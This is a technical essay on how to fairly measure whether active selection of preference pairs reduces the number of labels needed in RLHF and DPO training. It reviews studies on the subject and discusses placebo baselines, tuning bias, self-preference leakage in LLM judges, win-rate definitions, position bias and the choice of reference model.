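*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) tested selection strategies with both human and model labels. The task was to decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Crowdworkers labeled 3,800 comments for about 8 cents each, and GPT-5.2 labeled the same comments for about a tenth of a cent each. A second model, Qwen3.5, provided another set of labels.

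The team then hid the labels and revealed them only for the comments each method selected. They compared four active strategies with random selection, starting each with 30 labeled comments and adding 50 at a time, up to 530. They repeated this with four classifiers and ten seeds. None of the active strategies reliably beat random selection, whether the labels came from people or models.

These were classification labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about preferences. Hakimi and colleagues had also filtered the pool so that nearly all the comments concerned immigration, which may have limited how much the strategies could gain. But their design avoided the usual cost problem, and a preference study could copy it. The study would pay people to label a fixed pool of pairs once, have a simulator label the same pairs, and run every strategy on both sets of labels. At AlpacaFarm's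 prices, 10,000 human labels would cost $3,000, no matter how many strategies and seeds the study tested. If a strategy beat random selection only with the simulated labels, that would suggest the simulator's labels differ from people's in a way that favors the strategy.

This still leaves out the changing policy. To include it, the team could choose one strategy in simulation and then run a small online test with people. With two arms, three seeds per arm and 2,000 labels per run, the test would need 12,000 labels and cost $3,600. It would be too small to measure a tenfold saving, but it could show that a large advantage found in simulation disappears when people supply the labels.

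### When the labeler is also the judge

The Google DeepMind simulator supplies the training labels and also calculates the win rates. Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 for both jobs, and Lin and colleagues used the same reward model to label the training data and score the results. Oh and colleagues describe a separate judge in their method section, but in their experiments the model that labeled the training pairs also measured the win rate. They repeated the test with several labelers, from a weak DeBERTa reward model to the GPT-5 family, so their negative result doesn't depend on a single labeler.

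Using one model both to supply the labels and to evaluate the trained policy makes sense if the question is how quickly a method learns a particular labeler's preferences. But the labeler's quirks then count as quality. Suppose the model slightly favors bulleted lists. If the policy learns to write lists after 2,000 labels with one selection strategy and after 10,000 with random selection, the first strategy appears to save four-fifths of the labels, even if users don't care about lists. The bias doesn't cancel out in the comparison, because the policy learns to exploit it sooner under one strategy than the other.

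Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a related problem, which is that a judge may favor a model because that model was trained on data from the judge or a closely related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of responses. They then compared the copies in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, using the models that had written the training data as judges.

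Their leakage score measures how much each judge favors its own student:

$$\text{Leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{AA} - \bar{W}_A}{\bar{W}_A} + \frac{W_{BB} - \bar{W}_B}{\bar{W}_B}\right]$$

Here $W_{AA}$ is student A's win rate according to judge A, and $\bar{W}_A$ is the average of student A's win rates under the two judges. The terms for B are defined the same way. If each student's win rate is 60% under its own judge and 40% under the other, both averages are 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

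Between GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. But those students had imitated responses written by the judges, which is a stronger connection than learning from their preference labels. Further experiments with Mistral separated the two cases and tried more distant relatives:

| How the training data relates to the judge | Average leakage score |
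|---|---|
| The judge wrote the responses | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's responses wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge supplied preference labels for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to a label-saving experiment. If the two students were otherwise equal, 5.2% would mean that each judge gave its own student about 52.6% and the other 47.4%. That five-point spread is as large as many of the gains that active selection papers report. But Li and colleagues didn't compare selection strategies, so we can't correct a published result by subtracting five points. Both arms of a label-saving test normally use the same labeler, so leakage would distort the comparison only if one arm benefited from it more than the other.

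The cause seems to be partly stylistic. When Li and colleagues rewrote the responses to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were also poor at recognizing their own students' responses, so asking a judge whether its student wrote a response wouldn't reveal the problem.

### What a separate judge can fix

Using a judge other than the labeler stops a method from scoring higher by learning quirks that only the labeler has. The judge should come from a different family, or at least a different series, since the table shows leakage within a series. The 2.8% for another series is encouraging, but the judges in that test were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which may have shown less favoritism partly because they were worse at telling the responses apart.

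Preferences that the labeler and the judge share remain a problem. The leakage score between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, at –0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students. The score only detects differences between judges, so this could mean either that neither judge favored its own student or that both liked the same things. If two models both prefer longer answers, switching from one to the other won't remove the bias. A separate judge also can't correct the training labels, so a policy trained on a simulator's preferences will still have learned them.

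Changing the judge also changes what is measured, because a method may learn the labeler's preferences perfectly and still do badly with a judge whose preferences differ. Both win rates are therefore worth reporting. The labeler's verdict measures how quickly each arm learned the labeler's preferences, and the separate judge's verdict measures how much another evaluator values what it learned. If the reduction in labels is tenfold according to the labeler but close to zero according to the separate judge, the method has probably become efficient at learning the labeler's quirks, or the two models just have different preferences. Human judgments are needed to tell these explanations apart.

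A small human sample can help check an automated judge. In the study of activation-based label propagation, four people compared responses from models trained with DPO and a related method, and their results agreed in direction with the automated judge's in all six comparisons. Such agreement supports a claim about which arm is better, but a label-saving ratio needs more evidence because it also depends on how far apart the arms are and how quickly each improves.

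## Building a fair baseline

To measure what a selection strategy adds, a team has to run the same experiment twice and change only the rule that decides which pairs go to the labeler. But a new method usually comes with its own code and settings, and it often works in rounds that random selection doesn't need, so the two runs can differ in other ways too.

A placebo strategy can test whether the comparison is fair. It computes a score for every candidate pair but ignores the scores and picks pairs at random, so its label-saving ratio over random selection should be about 1. If the ratio is well above 1, something else differs between the arms. A team with a simulated labeler can run this check on its own code by shuffling the scores just before the selection step.

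### How unequal arms create a false saving

In these three invented comparisons, the placebo appears to save labels.

| What differs | The placebo arm | The baseline arm | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | All its prompts ask for help with writing, as the test prompts do | Half its prompts ask for code, and labels on code don't improve writing | 2-fold |
| Starting model | Starts from a model whose earlier fine-tuning was worth 10,000 labels, and reaches the target with 10,000 more | Starts without that fine-tuning and needs 20,000 | 2-fold |
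| Labels | Three people judge each pair and the majority wins, but the team counts pairs | One person judges each pair | about 1.4-fold |

The last figure assumes that each person errs 10% of the time, so a majority of three errs 2.8% of the time. For close pairs, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the error rate. The placebo has a lower error rate than the baseline, so it needs fewer pairs, but it would need more than twice as many labels if the team counted every judgment (own arithmetic).

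A strategy may choose its own prompts, as long as both arms choose from the same pool. Many strategies can't score anything until they have a partly trained model. If the active arm gets 1,000 random labels to train one, the baseline should get the same labels and start from the same model.

A random baseline can generate only two responses per prompt without affecting its labels, because two responses drawn at random from sixteen are no different from two fresh ones. The number of responses does matter if the policy also learns from those that aren't labeled. Suppose the scores of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Two random responses then differ by 1.1 on average, while the best and worst of sixteen differ by 3.5. Training the policy on the best and worst therefore gives it a much clearer signal, and this requires no extra labels because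 a reward model supplies the scores. If only the placebo arm does this, it will probably improve faster than the baseline.

The number of training updates can differ even when the number of labels is the same. Suppose the placebo arm collects 10,000 labels in ten equal rounds and, after each round, trains for one pass over everything collected so far without resetting the model. By the end it has processed 55,000 pairs, counting repeats. A baseline that collects its 10,000 labels at once and trains for one pass has processed only 10,000. If one pass is too little training, the placebo will look better, although the baseline could have caught up with more passes over the same labels. The simplest remedy is to train the baseline in the same loop, with the same rounds and resets.

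The methods should also share the same training loss. In a comparison on summarizing Reddit posts, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) trains every method with DPO, so a better loss can't explain the differences between them. The experiments also cover three model sizes and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. Including the other losses helps check whether a gain depends on DPO.

Unequal tuning is perhaps the easiest way to favor a method by accident. Suppose the win rates of runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of one point. If a team tries ten settings for the placebo and reports the best run, that run will score about 1.5 points above the average even if the settings have no effect. A baseline run once with default settings doesn't get this advantage. On Task A in the first section, random selection rises from 60% at 10,000 labels to only 61.4% at 40,000,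 so a 1.5-point gain from luck would look like a more than fourfold saving in labels.

To make the comparison fair, a team can give the new method and the baseline the same number of tuning trials, choose the settings on one set of prompts, and measure the win rate on another. Asghari and colleagues reserved 1,000 prompts for choosing settings and a separate 1,000 for the final evaluation. Rerunning the chosen settings with new random seeds removes the luck that came from picking the best run.

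### Tuning the random baseline

In image classification, tuning the baseline alone has overturned published comparisons. Lüth and colleagues tuned a classifier's learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and data augmentation (random changes to the training images), then trained it on labels for randomly chosen images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, this random baseline beat the originally published results of several recent active learning methods. Lüth and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Munjal and colleagues, in which a tuned random baseline outperformed newer strategies run with their inventors' proposed settings.

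The newer strategies might also improve with better tuning, so these results don't prove that selection is useless. But as Lüth and colleagues point out, a strategy has no practical value if a better learning rate can produce the same gain without it.

Prior work found that most active learning studies don't report how they chose their settings, which typically come from experiments in which every image had a label. A preference study can make the same mistake in both arms by using settings chosen for a much larger dataset. Suppose a team takes its DPO settings from a dataset of 60,000 pairs, where one pass in batches of 64 gives about 940 updates. With 1,000 labels, one pass gives only 16 updates, which may barely move the policy. If the selected pairs move it faster than random ones, selection looks valuable at this budget, but a few more passes might have given the random arm the same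 improvement. The comparison is misleading even though both arms had the same settings and neither was tuned.

Copying settings from one arm to the other causes a milder version of the problem. If the team spends a month tuning the learning rate for the active arm and then reuses it for the baseline, only the active arm has been tuned. The best learning rate for the baseline may differ, since a random batch produces different gradients from a batch of pairs with large predicted gaps.

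Munjal and colleagues ran a full grid search for every strategy after every round of labeling, which takes more compute than most teams have. Lüth and colleagues tune only once per experiment. They train on the starting labels with different settings and compare the results on a separate validation set before any strategy has selected examples, so the settings can't have adapted to one strategy's picks. However, settings chosen with few labels may not work well with many. For preference training, a team could tune the random arm at two or three label budgets and give the active arm the same number of tuning trials at each.

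Lüth and colleagues also want active learning compared with other ways to get more from few labels, such as pretraining the classifier on unlabeled images. In preference training, one such alternative is online collection, which may save labels without changing how pairs are selected. A study that introduces both online collection and a new selection method therefore needs an arm that collects labels online for randomly selected pairs.

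### The four arms of the DeepMind study

The Google DeepMind study has such an arm. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, named here for convenience:

| Arm | Model that writes the responses | Pair sent to the labeler | Training schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two sampled responses | Fit the reward model to all the labels, then train the policy |
| Periodic | A policy replaced every 400 batches | Two sampled responses | Retrain both models from their starting points after each period |
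| Online-random | The current policy | Two of sixteen, at random | Update both models after every 64 labels |
| Online-active | The current policy | The two of sixteen that cause the most disagreement in an ensemble | As in online-random, plus updates to the ensemble |

All four start from the same 9-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma family, after ordinary fine-tuning but before any RLHF. They use the same 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding, math and summarization. To make the candidates differ, the policy samples each token from the five most likely. In the final evaluation, it always takes the most likely token.

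The periodic arm gets its first new policy after 400 batches of 64 labels, or 25,600 labels (our calculation). Until then it is the same as the offline arm, so it can't have gained anything from newer responses at the 20,000 labels in the headline result.

To choose a pair, the online-active arm uses an ensemble of 100 small networks that share the reward model's main body. For each of the 120 possible pairs, every network predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the method sends the labeler the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. With only four networks and three of the pairs, the calculation might look like this (invented numbers):

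| Pair | Predictions of the four networks | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88, 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.0002 |
| C and D | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.00005 |
| E and F | 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.0725 |

The rule picks E and F from these three pairs. The networks all predict that A beats B and that C and D are about equal, so a label on either pair would add little information. The rule selects pairs within each prompt but does not select the prompts themselves. Asghari and colleagues list prompt selection as future work.

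Both online arms also depend on a change to the policy update. For an ordered pair of responses, the ordinary update raises or lowers the log-probability of the first response in proportion to

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's probability that the first response wins, and $\epsilon$ is zero. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders. If $p = 0.8$, the better response gets a push of +0.3 and the worse one a push of –0.3. To prevent the late collapse of online training, Asghari and colleagues make $\epsilon$ a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, the pushes would be +0.35 and –0.25, so the pair as a whole would become more likely. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint also avoided the collapse, but both gave worse results.

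They demonstrate the effect but don't explain it. One plausible reason is that lowering a response's probability doesn't control which other responses become more likely, and over thousands of updates some of that probability may go to bad text that the reward model never scores. Whatever the cause, a random arm without the nudge would have collapsed late in training, and the active arm would have won for a reason unrelated to selection. According to its description, the online-active arm is trained similarly to the online-random arm apart from the ensemble, so both appear to have used the nudge.

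### What the tenfold figure compares

The tenfold saving comes from comparing the online-active arm with the offline arm, which differ in more than selection. The offline arm has no nudge and trains the policy on two random responses per prompt, while the online arms also use the best and worst of sixteen, as scored by the reward model. After each batch of 64 labels, the online arms also train on another 64 unlabeled prompts.

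For every 64 labels, an online arm generates 2,048 responses and computes policy updates from 512 ordered pairs, while the offline arm generates 256 responses and uses 128 pairs. But the offline arm has ten times as many labels at the headline comparison, so overall it generates more responses, 800,000 against 640,000, and uses more ordered pairs, 400,000 against 160,000 (own arithmetic). The tenfold reduction in labels therefore doesn't come from generating more text or training on more pairs overall.

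The headline comparison is the right one for a team that now runs offline RLHF and is considering the whole new system, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in labels comes from choosing pairs well. Comparing online-random with online-active is better for that, because both sample sixteen responses and update after every batch. Apart from the rule for choosing pairs and the ensemble, the only stated difference is that the online-active reward model ends in a small neural network instead of a single linear layer. Asghari and colleagues report that this change didn't help the other arms.

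Their main results plot shows the win rates of all four arms as labels accumulate. They write that the three newer arms do much better than offline RLHF, and that information-directed exploration, their name for the online-active arm, shows a particularly large improvement. They conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration "each offer enormous gains", but the text gives no number for the step from online-random to online-active, either in win rate or in labels. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, says plain online and periodic RLHF "help but do not close the gap", also without giving numbers.

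The number of labels online-random needs is missing, and it matters because the savings from each step of the ladder multiply. The table uses three invented values for this number to show how the tenfold saving, from 200,000 labels to 20,000, would split between the steps.

| Labels needed by online-random | Saving from offline to online-random | Further saving from selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2-fold | 5-fold |
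| 50,000 | 4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 22,000 | 9.1-fold | 1.1-fold |

All three rows are consistent with the headline. A team that already collects labels online would save only the amount in the last column. The projected 1,000-fold gain is ambiguous in the same way because it also compares online-active with offline.

Even the published curve for online-random would measure the effect of selection only in combination with the rest of the online system. The study has no arm that actively selects pairs for offline training, so it can't show whether the same selection rule would help a team that has to collect all its labels at once.

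### Selection on its own, in online DPO

Oh and colleagues designed their study to isolate the change from random to active selection. Both arms use online DPO, and within each comparison they share the same prompt pool, starting model, optimizer settings and number of updates. The study covers harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples for each setting. It uses four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Every run lasts 625 steps, and each combination has three seeds. To save compute, the team used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

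The active arm uses one strategy with two stages. It first ranks prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, which it estimates from $M$ samples:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)} \mid x\big)$$

The method keeps the prompts with the highest values. Among the candidate responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest reward margin, $|s(y_1) - s(y_2)|$, where $s$ is the policy's implicit DPO score. The random arm picks pairs uniformly.

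The entropy formula sums log-probabilities over a whole response, so its value grows with length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a response of 10 tokens contributes 6.9 and one of 200 tokens contributes 139. Unless the code divides by length, the first stage will favor prompts that call for long answers. That would be a legitimate part of the strategy, since both arms have the same pool, but it could leave the active arm with less training on short answers.

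The clearest result comes from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general instructions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on labels from GPT-5, which also served as the judge. The trained model's win rate against its own starting point was 0.547 with random selection and 0.490 with active selection. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.001 and 0.009, much smaller than the gap of 5.7 percentage points. So random selection improved the model a little, while active selection made it no better, even when judged by the model that supplied its labels. This is one of 27 combinations of task, labeler and model in the study, and active selection does better in some of the others.

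Oh and colleagues attribute their results to the strength of modern pretrained models. In their view, such a model can already give good answers, and preference training mainly adjusts its style. The responses it samples are varied and close to what it needs to learn from, so almost any pair is useful and a clever rule for choosing pairs adds little.

This would explain a tie between the arms, but not why active selection did nearly six points worse. The strategy itself may be part of the reason, since the policy learns little from a pair with a large margin when the labeler agrees with its scores. A skew toward prompts with long answers could also hurt. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because they include no second strategy and no model with weak pretraining.

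The prompt stage may also have had little room to help. If each prompt supplies one pair, the roughly 10,000 labels in a run are enough to cover a pool of 10,000 prompts once. A strategy can then choose different prompts than random selection would only by skipping some and repeating others. The starting model had also been fine-tuned on good responses to what appear to be the same prompts. A pool of 100,000 prompts with the same label budget would give the strategy more to choose from.

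Oh and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters and only one selection strategy, and suggest that diversity-based rules might behave differently. Their datasets don't cover code or long reasoning. They also found that active selection sometimes protected fragile models from losing general abilities, which win rate alone doesn't measure.

### Why the two studies can both be right

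Most of the conflict between the two studies disappears when we compare only matching arms. Oh and colleagues have no offline arm, so they have no result to compare with the tenfold figure. Both headline results can be correct if online collection and better policy updates account for nearly all of the DeepMind saving.

The methods also differ at almost every point where selection could matter:

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
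|---|---|---|
| What the labels train | A reward model, which then trains the policy | The policy directly, through DPO |
| What the strategy selects | A pair for every prompt | Prompts, then pairs |
| Rule for pairs | Most disagreement between 100 networks | Largest margin in the policy's own scores |
| Label budget | A curve up to 200,000 | About 10,000 |
| Seeds per arm | None stated | 3 |

The two pair rules can make opposite choices. In the earlier example, the variance rule picked E and F, the pair the networks disagreed on. If the policy's implicit scores matched the average predictions, the margin rule would pick A and B, where every network already expected A to win. If the margin rule fails, that is therefore only weak evidence against the variance rule.

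The reward model may matter as much as the selection rule. In DPO, a label affects the policy only through its own pair. In the DeepMind system, a label changes a reward model that then scores sixteen responses to each of 128 prompts before the next labels arrive, so an informative label can benefit training far beyond its own pair. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model, which improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with their full online method. This result concerns online training in general, because they don't report whether active selection helped in that version.

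One disagreement remains, over why random pairs are hard to beat. Oh and colleagues argue that a modern model's own responses are already varied and informative. But the DeepMind policy is also a modern model choosing among its own responses. If the step from online-random to online-active is as large as Asghari and colleagues suggest, strong pretraining can't be enough to make selection pointless. Neither study includes a direct test, which would run random selection, the margin rule and the variance rule in the same online system, with the same sixteen candidates per prompt.

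## Setting up the win-rate comparison

After training, a team has two policies and must find out which one writes better responses. The usual measure is the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's response to a reference response to the same prompt. This definition leaves many choices open, so two careful teams can get quite different win rates from the same two policies.

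### Probabilities, votes and ties

Some judges return a probability for each prompt, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. Others return a verdict, and the win rate is the share of wins, usually with each tie counted as half a win:

$$W_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P\big(y_i \succ y_i^{\text{ref}} \mid x_i\big), \qquad W_{\text{vote}} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

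Here $N$ is the number of test prompts, $y_i$ is the trained model's response to prompt $x_i$, and $y_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference response. Asghari and colleagues average the probabilities from their simulator. Muldrew and colleagues count verdicts from GPT-4, which had to pick a winner even when both responses were poor.

If each verdict is a random draw with the probability in the first formula, the two forms agree on average, but the votes are noisier. A judge near temperature zero gives almost the same verdict every time, however slight its preference, so the two forms can differ a lot. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library in which the judge scores each response from 0 to 10. The library multiplies the score difference by 0.3 and applies the logistic function. If the trained model gets 8 and the reference gets 7 on every prompt, the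 averaged probability is 57.4%, while counting votes gives 100%. No policy can score above 95.3% in the first form, because the score difference can't exceed 10 (own arithmetic). Either form is fine for comparing two arms, but a result in one form can't be compared with a published result in the other.

Ties need a rule too. AlpacaEval 2, a common benchmark, doesn't allow them and Arena-Hard does, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) notes. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, gives half a win to each side. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) instead has the judge see every pair in both orders and discards the pairs on which its preference changes. The rule can decide which arm looks better. Suppose that on 100 prompts arm A has 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 undecided pairs, and arm B has 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 undecided pairs (invented numbers):

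| Rule for undecided pairs | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as half a win | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Discard | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Count as no win | 50.0% | 40.0% |

Counting a tie as half a win is the safest choice because it keeps every prompt and makes the two sides' win rates add up to 100%. Discarding ties leaves the two arms with scores from different sets of prompts.

### Prompts, decoding and instructions

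The test prompts should resemble the requests the finished model will receive, and neither strategy must be able to choose them for training. The choice of test prompts matters more when a strategy selects its own training prompts, because a test set that resembles those selections will favor it. A random sample held back from the original pool before selection starts favors neither strategy. Both models should answer the same prompts so that neither gets a harder set.

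Decoding is the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. Asghari and colleagues always take the most likely token, which gives one fixed response per prompt. Muldrew and colleagues sample, but at a temperature of 0.25 rather than the 0.7 they use in training. Lowering the temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. A token that is twice as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes 16 times as likely at 0.25, but only 2.7 times as likely at 0.7 (own arithmetic). The policies and the reference model need the same decoding settings, or differences in sampling will affect the win rate. They also need the same generous length limit, because a tight one cuts off the answers of whichever model writes more.

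The judge's instructions define what counts as better. For movie reviews, Muldrew and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer the most positive review, provided it was grammatical, consistent and not repetitive. For summaries, they told it to prefer the one that covered the most important points without irrelevant details. The second instruction penalizes padding in a way the first doesn't, so a policy that learned to write longer outputs would score differently on the two tasks.

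Small changes to the judge's instructions can have unexpected effects. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that letting the judge reason before its verdict made it less sensitive to the order of the responses but led to more cyclic preferences, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Allowing ties increased both order sensitivity and cyclic preferences. A team should settle on the instructions before it sees any results and use the same ones for both arms.

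The same goes for the judge's version. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that companies update closed models silently and later retire them, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4o. If a team evaluates the random arm in March and the active arm in June, the judge may have changed in between. Saving all the responses and judging them together at the end avoids this.

### Both presentation orders

Many judges favor a response because of its position. Suppose one policy is better than the other by 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the judge adds a bonus of 1 to whichever response comes first. The better policy then wins with probability $\sigma(1.3) = 0.786$ when its response comes first and $\sigma(-0.7) = 0.332$ when it comes second. A team that always puts the better policy's response second would report a clear loss for that policy. Averaging the two orders gives 0.559, which is close to the unbiased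 0.574 but still biased slightly toward 0.5 (own arithmetic).

Muldrew and colleagues put the responses in random order, which gives the same average as judging every pair in both orders, but with some extra noise. Using both orders removes that noise but doubles the number of judgments, and the extra judgments could have covered more prompts instead. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, using both orders reduced cyclic preferences by 17% to 44% relative to random order. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it did slightly worse than random order. Averaging the two orders couldn't recover a consistent preference from that model because its judgments depended so heavily on position. In more than 96% of the three-way comparisons, at least one preference changed when the responses swapped places.

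### Four possible references

Label-saving studies usually compare the trained policy with the model it started from. The win rate begins at 50% and shows how far the labels have moved the policy. Asghari and colleagues use this reference, as do Muldrew and colleagues for movie reviews. However, a policy that improves a lot soon wins nearly every comparison, which leaves little room to measure further gains. Win rates also can't be compared across studies that use different starting models.

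Human responses don't depend on the starting model. For the Reddit summarization task, Muldrew and colleagues used human-written summaries of the test posts. The random arm won 51% of comparisons against these after 128 labels and 56% after 512, which left plenty of room to measure further improvement. But few datasets include human responses, and the quality of those responses varies with the writer.

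Using a strong outside model as the reference makes the result comparable with published scores, but small policies tend to lose to it. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, where the reference is GPT-4 Turbo. The Llama model won 3.7% of comparisons after ordinary fine-tuning and 17.7% after DPO.

The last option is to compare the two arms' policies with each other. This gives the most direct answer to which arm is better, but it is awkward for a budget curve. With two arms and five budgets, comparing each policy with a fixed reference takes ten sets of judgments, while comparing every active policy with every random one takes 25.

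The next table shows how much the choice of reference affects the comparison between two policies with Bradley-Terry scores of 1.0 and 1.3. Only the reference changes, and the figures are my own calculations.

| Reference's score | Win rate of the policy at 1.0 | Win rate of the policy at 1.3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| –2 (a weak model) | 0.953 | 0.964 | about 1 point |
| 0 (say, the starting model) | 0.731 | 0.786 | 5.5 points |
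| 1.0 (the rival policy itself) | 0.500 | 0.574 | 7.4 points |
| 4 (a strong outside model) | 0.047 | 0.063 | 1.6 points |

The difference in quality is the same in every row, but the gap in win rate is large near 50%, where the logistic curve is steepest. When the reference is much weaker or much stronger than both policies, the comparison saturates and the gap almost disappears.

### Comparing gaps in log-odds

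Converting win rates to log-odds undoes this compression, as long as the Bradley-Terry model holds. The log-odds of a win rate $p$ are $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which under that model equals the difference between the policy's score and the reference's. A four-point rise in win rate adds 0.16 to the log-odds if it is from 0.50 to 0.54, but 0.45 if it is from 0.88 to 0.92.

Muldrew and colleagues report almost this exact comparison. With the largest budget on each task, random selection reached a win rate of 0.88 on movie reviews and 0.56 on summaries, while the best active strategy reached 0.92 and 0.60. In log-odds, the active strategies were ahead by 0.45 on reviews and 0.16 on summaries. If the conversion holds, the active policy would beat the random one about 61% of the time on reviews but only 54% on summaries. The published win rates are rounded to two decimal places, so the log-odds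 gap on reviews could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.57 from rounding alone (own arithmetic).

The scale can also affect whether an advantage seems to fade. On movie reviews, the strategy that combined entropy with the margin rule led random selection by five percentage points at 256 labels (0.81 against 0.76) and by four at 768, but its lead in log-odds grew from 0.30 to 0.45.

The label-saving ratio is the same whether quality is measured by win rate or log-odds. Two policies with equal win rates against the same reference also have equal log-odds, so each method's curve reaches a given quality at the same label budget on either scale. But saturation makes the ratio harder to measure, because a small error in a nearly flat curve greatly changes the estimated budget.

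### When the conversion fails

Log-odds recover the difference between two policies only if that difference is about the same on every prompt and the judge's preferences fit a single scale, and often neither condition holds.

Suppose half the test prompts are writing tasks and half are coding tasks. In this invented example, policy A scores 3 on writing and 0 on code, policy B scores 1.2 on both, and the reference scores 0 on both.

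| Comparison | Writing | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against the reference | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.726 |
| B against the reference | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| A against B | 0.858 | 0.231 | 0.545 |

B has the higher win rate against the reference, but A wins 54.5% of their direct comparisons. The log-odds conversion would predict 44%. The ranking reverses even though the judge is perfectly consistent, because A's large lead over B on writing adds little to its win rate against a reference that it already beats almost every time. A selection strategy could easily produce a policy like A by using most of its labels on one kind of prompt, so it helps to report win rates separately for each kind.

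Judges can also be inconsistent. Xu and colleagues looked for cyclic preferences among sets of three models (A over B, B over C, but C over A) on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic on 4% to 8% of prompts and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when all three models were about equally good, which is a concern for label-saving tests because the two arms are usually close in quality. These judges are old, and Xu and colleagues leave newer ones to future work.

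Over a whole test set the cycles mostly cancel. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no case in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A on average. The sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. In log-odds the prediction was off by 0.19, which is more than the gap between the arms on Muldrew and colleagues' summaries (own arithmetic). Part of the discrepancy could come from differences between prompts, as in the table above, rather than from the judge.

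When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the reference in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. This figure exaggerates the instability, since two nearly equal models can easily swap places.

None of this makes a win rate against a fixed reference wrong. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) points out that win rates don't require transitive preferences, whereas rankings based on the Bradley-Terry model do. A team assumes transitivity when it infers how the arms compare with each other from their win rates against a third model.

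### Which reference works best

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of the choice of reference model. The researchers had five judges compare every pair among 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, making more than 860,000 comparisons. They then checked how well the ranking from each single reference matched the ranking from all pairs.

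With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model in that group, and the worst was o3, the strongest. The rank correlations were 0.957 and 0.818, so the Gemma ranking put about 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order and the o3 ranking about 21 (our calculation). The weakest models were also poor references. Across the study, the choice of reference affected the rankings about as much as the choice of judge.

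The reason is again saturation, since o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave little information about which of the others was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if they get different verdicts against the reference, counting a clear win and a slight win as different. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest of any reference. Even with a good reference, then, more than a third of the judgments are uninformative, which raises the number of prompts a test needs.

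They recommend comparing every pair of models directly, without an outside reference, when there are three models or fewer, because this takes no more judgments than comparing each model with a reference. This suits a label-saving test at a single budget, which has only three policies: the random arm, the active arm and the starting model.

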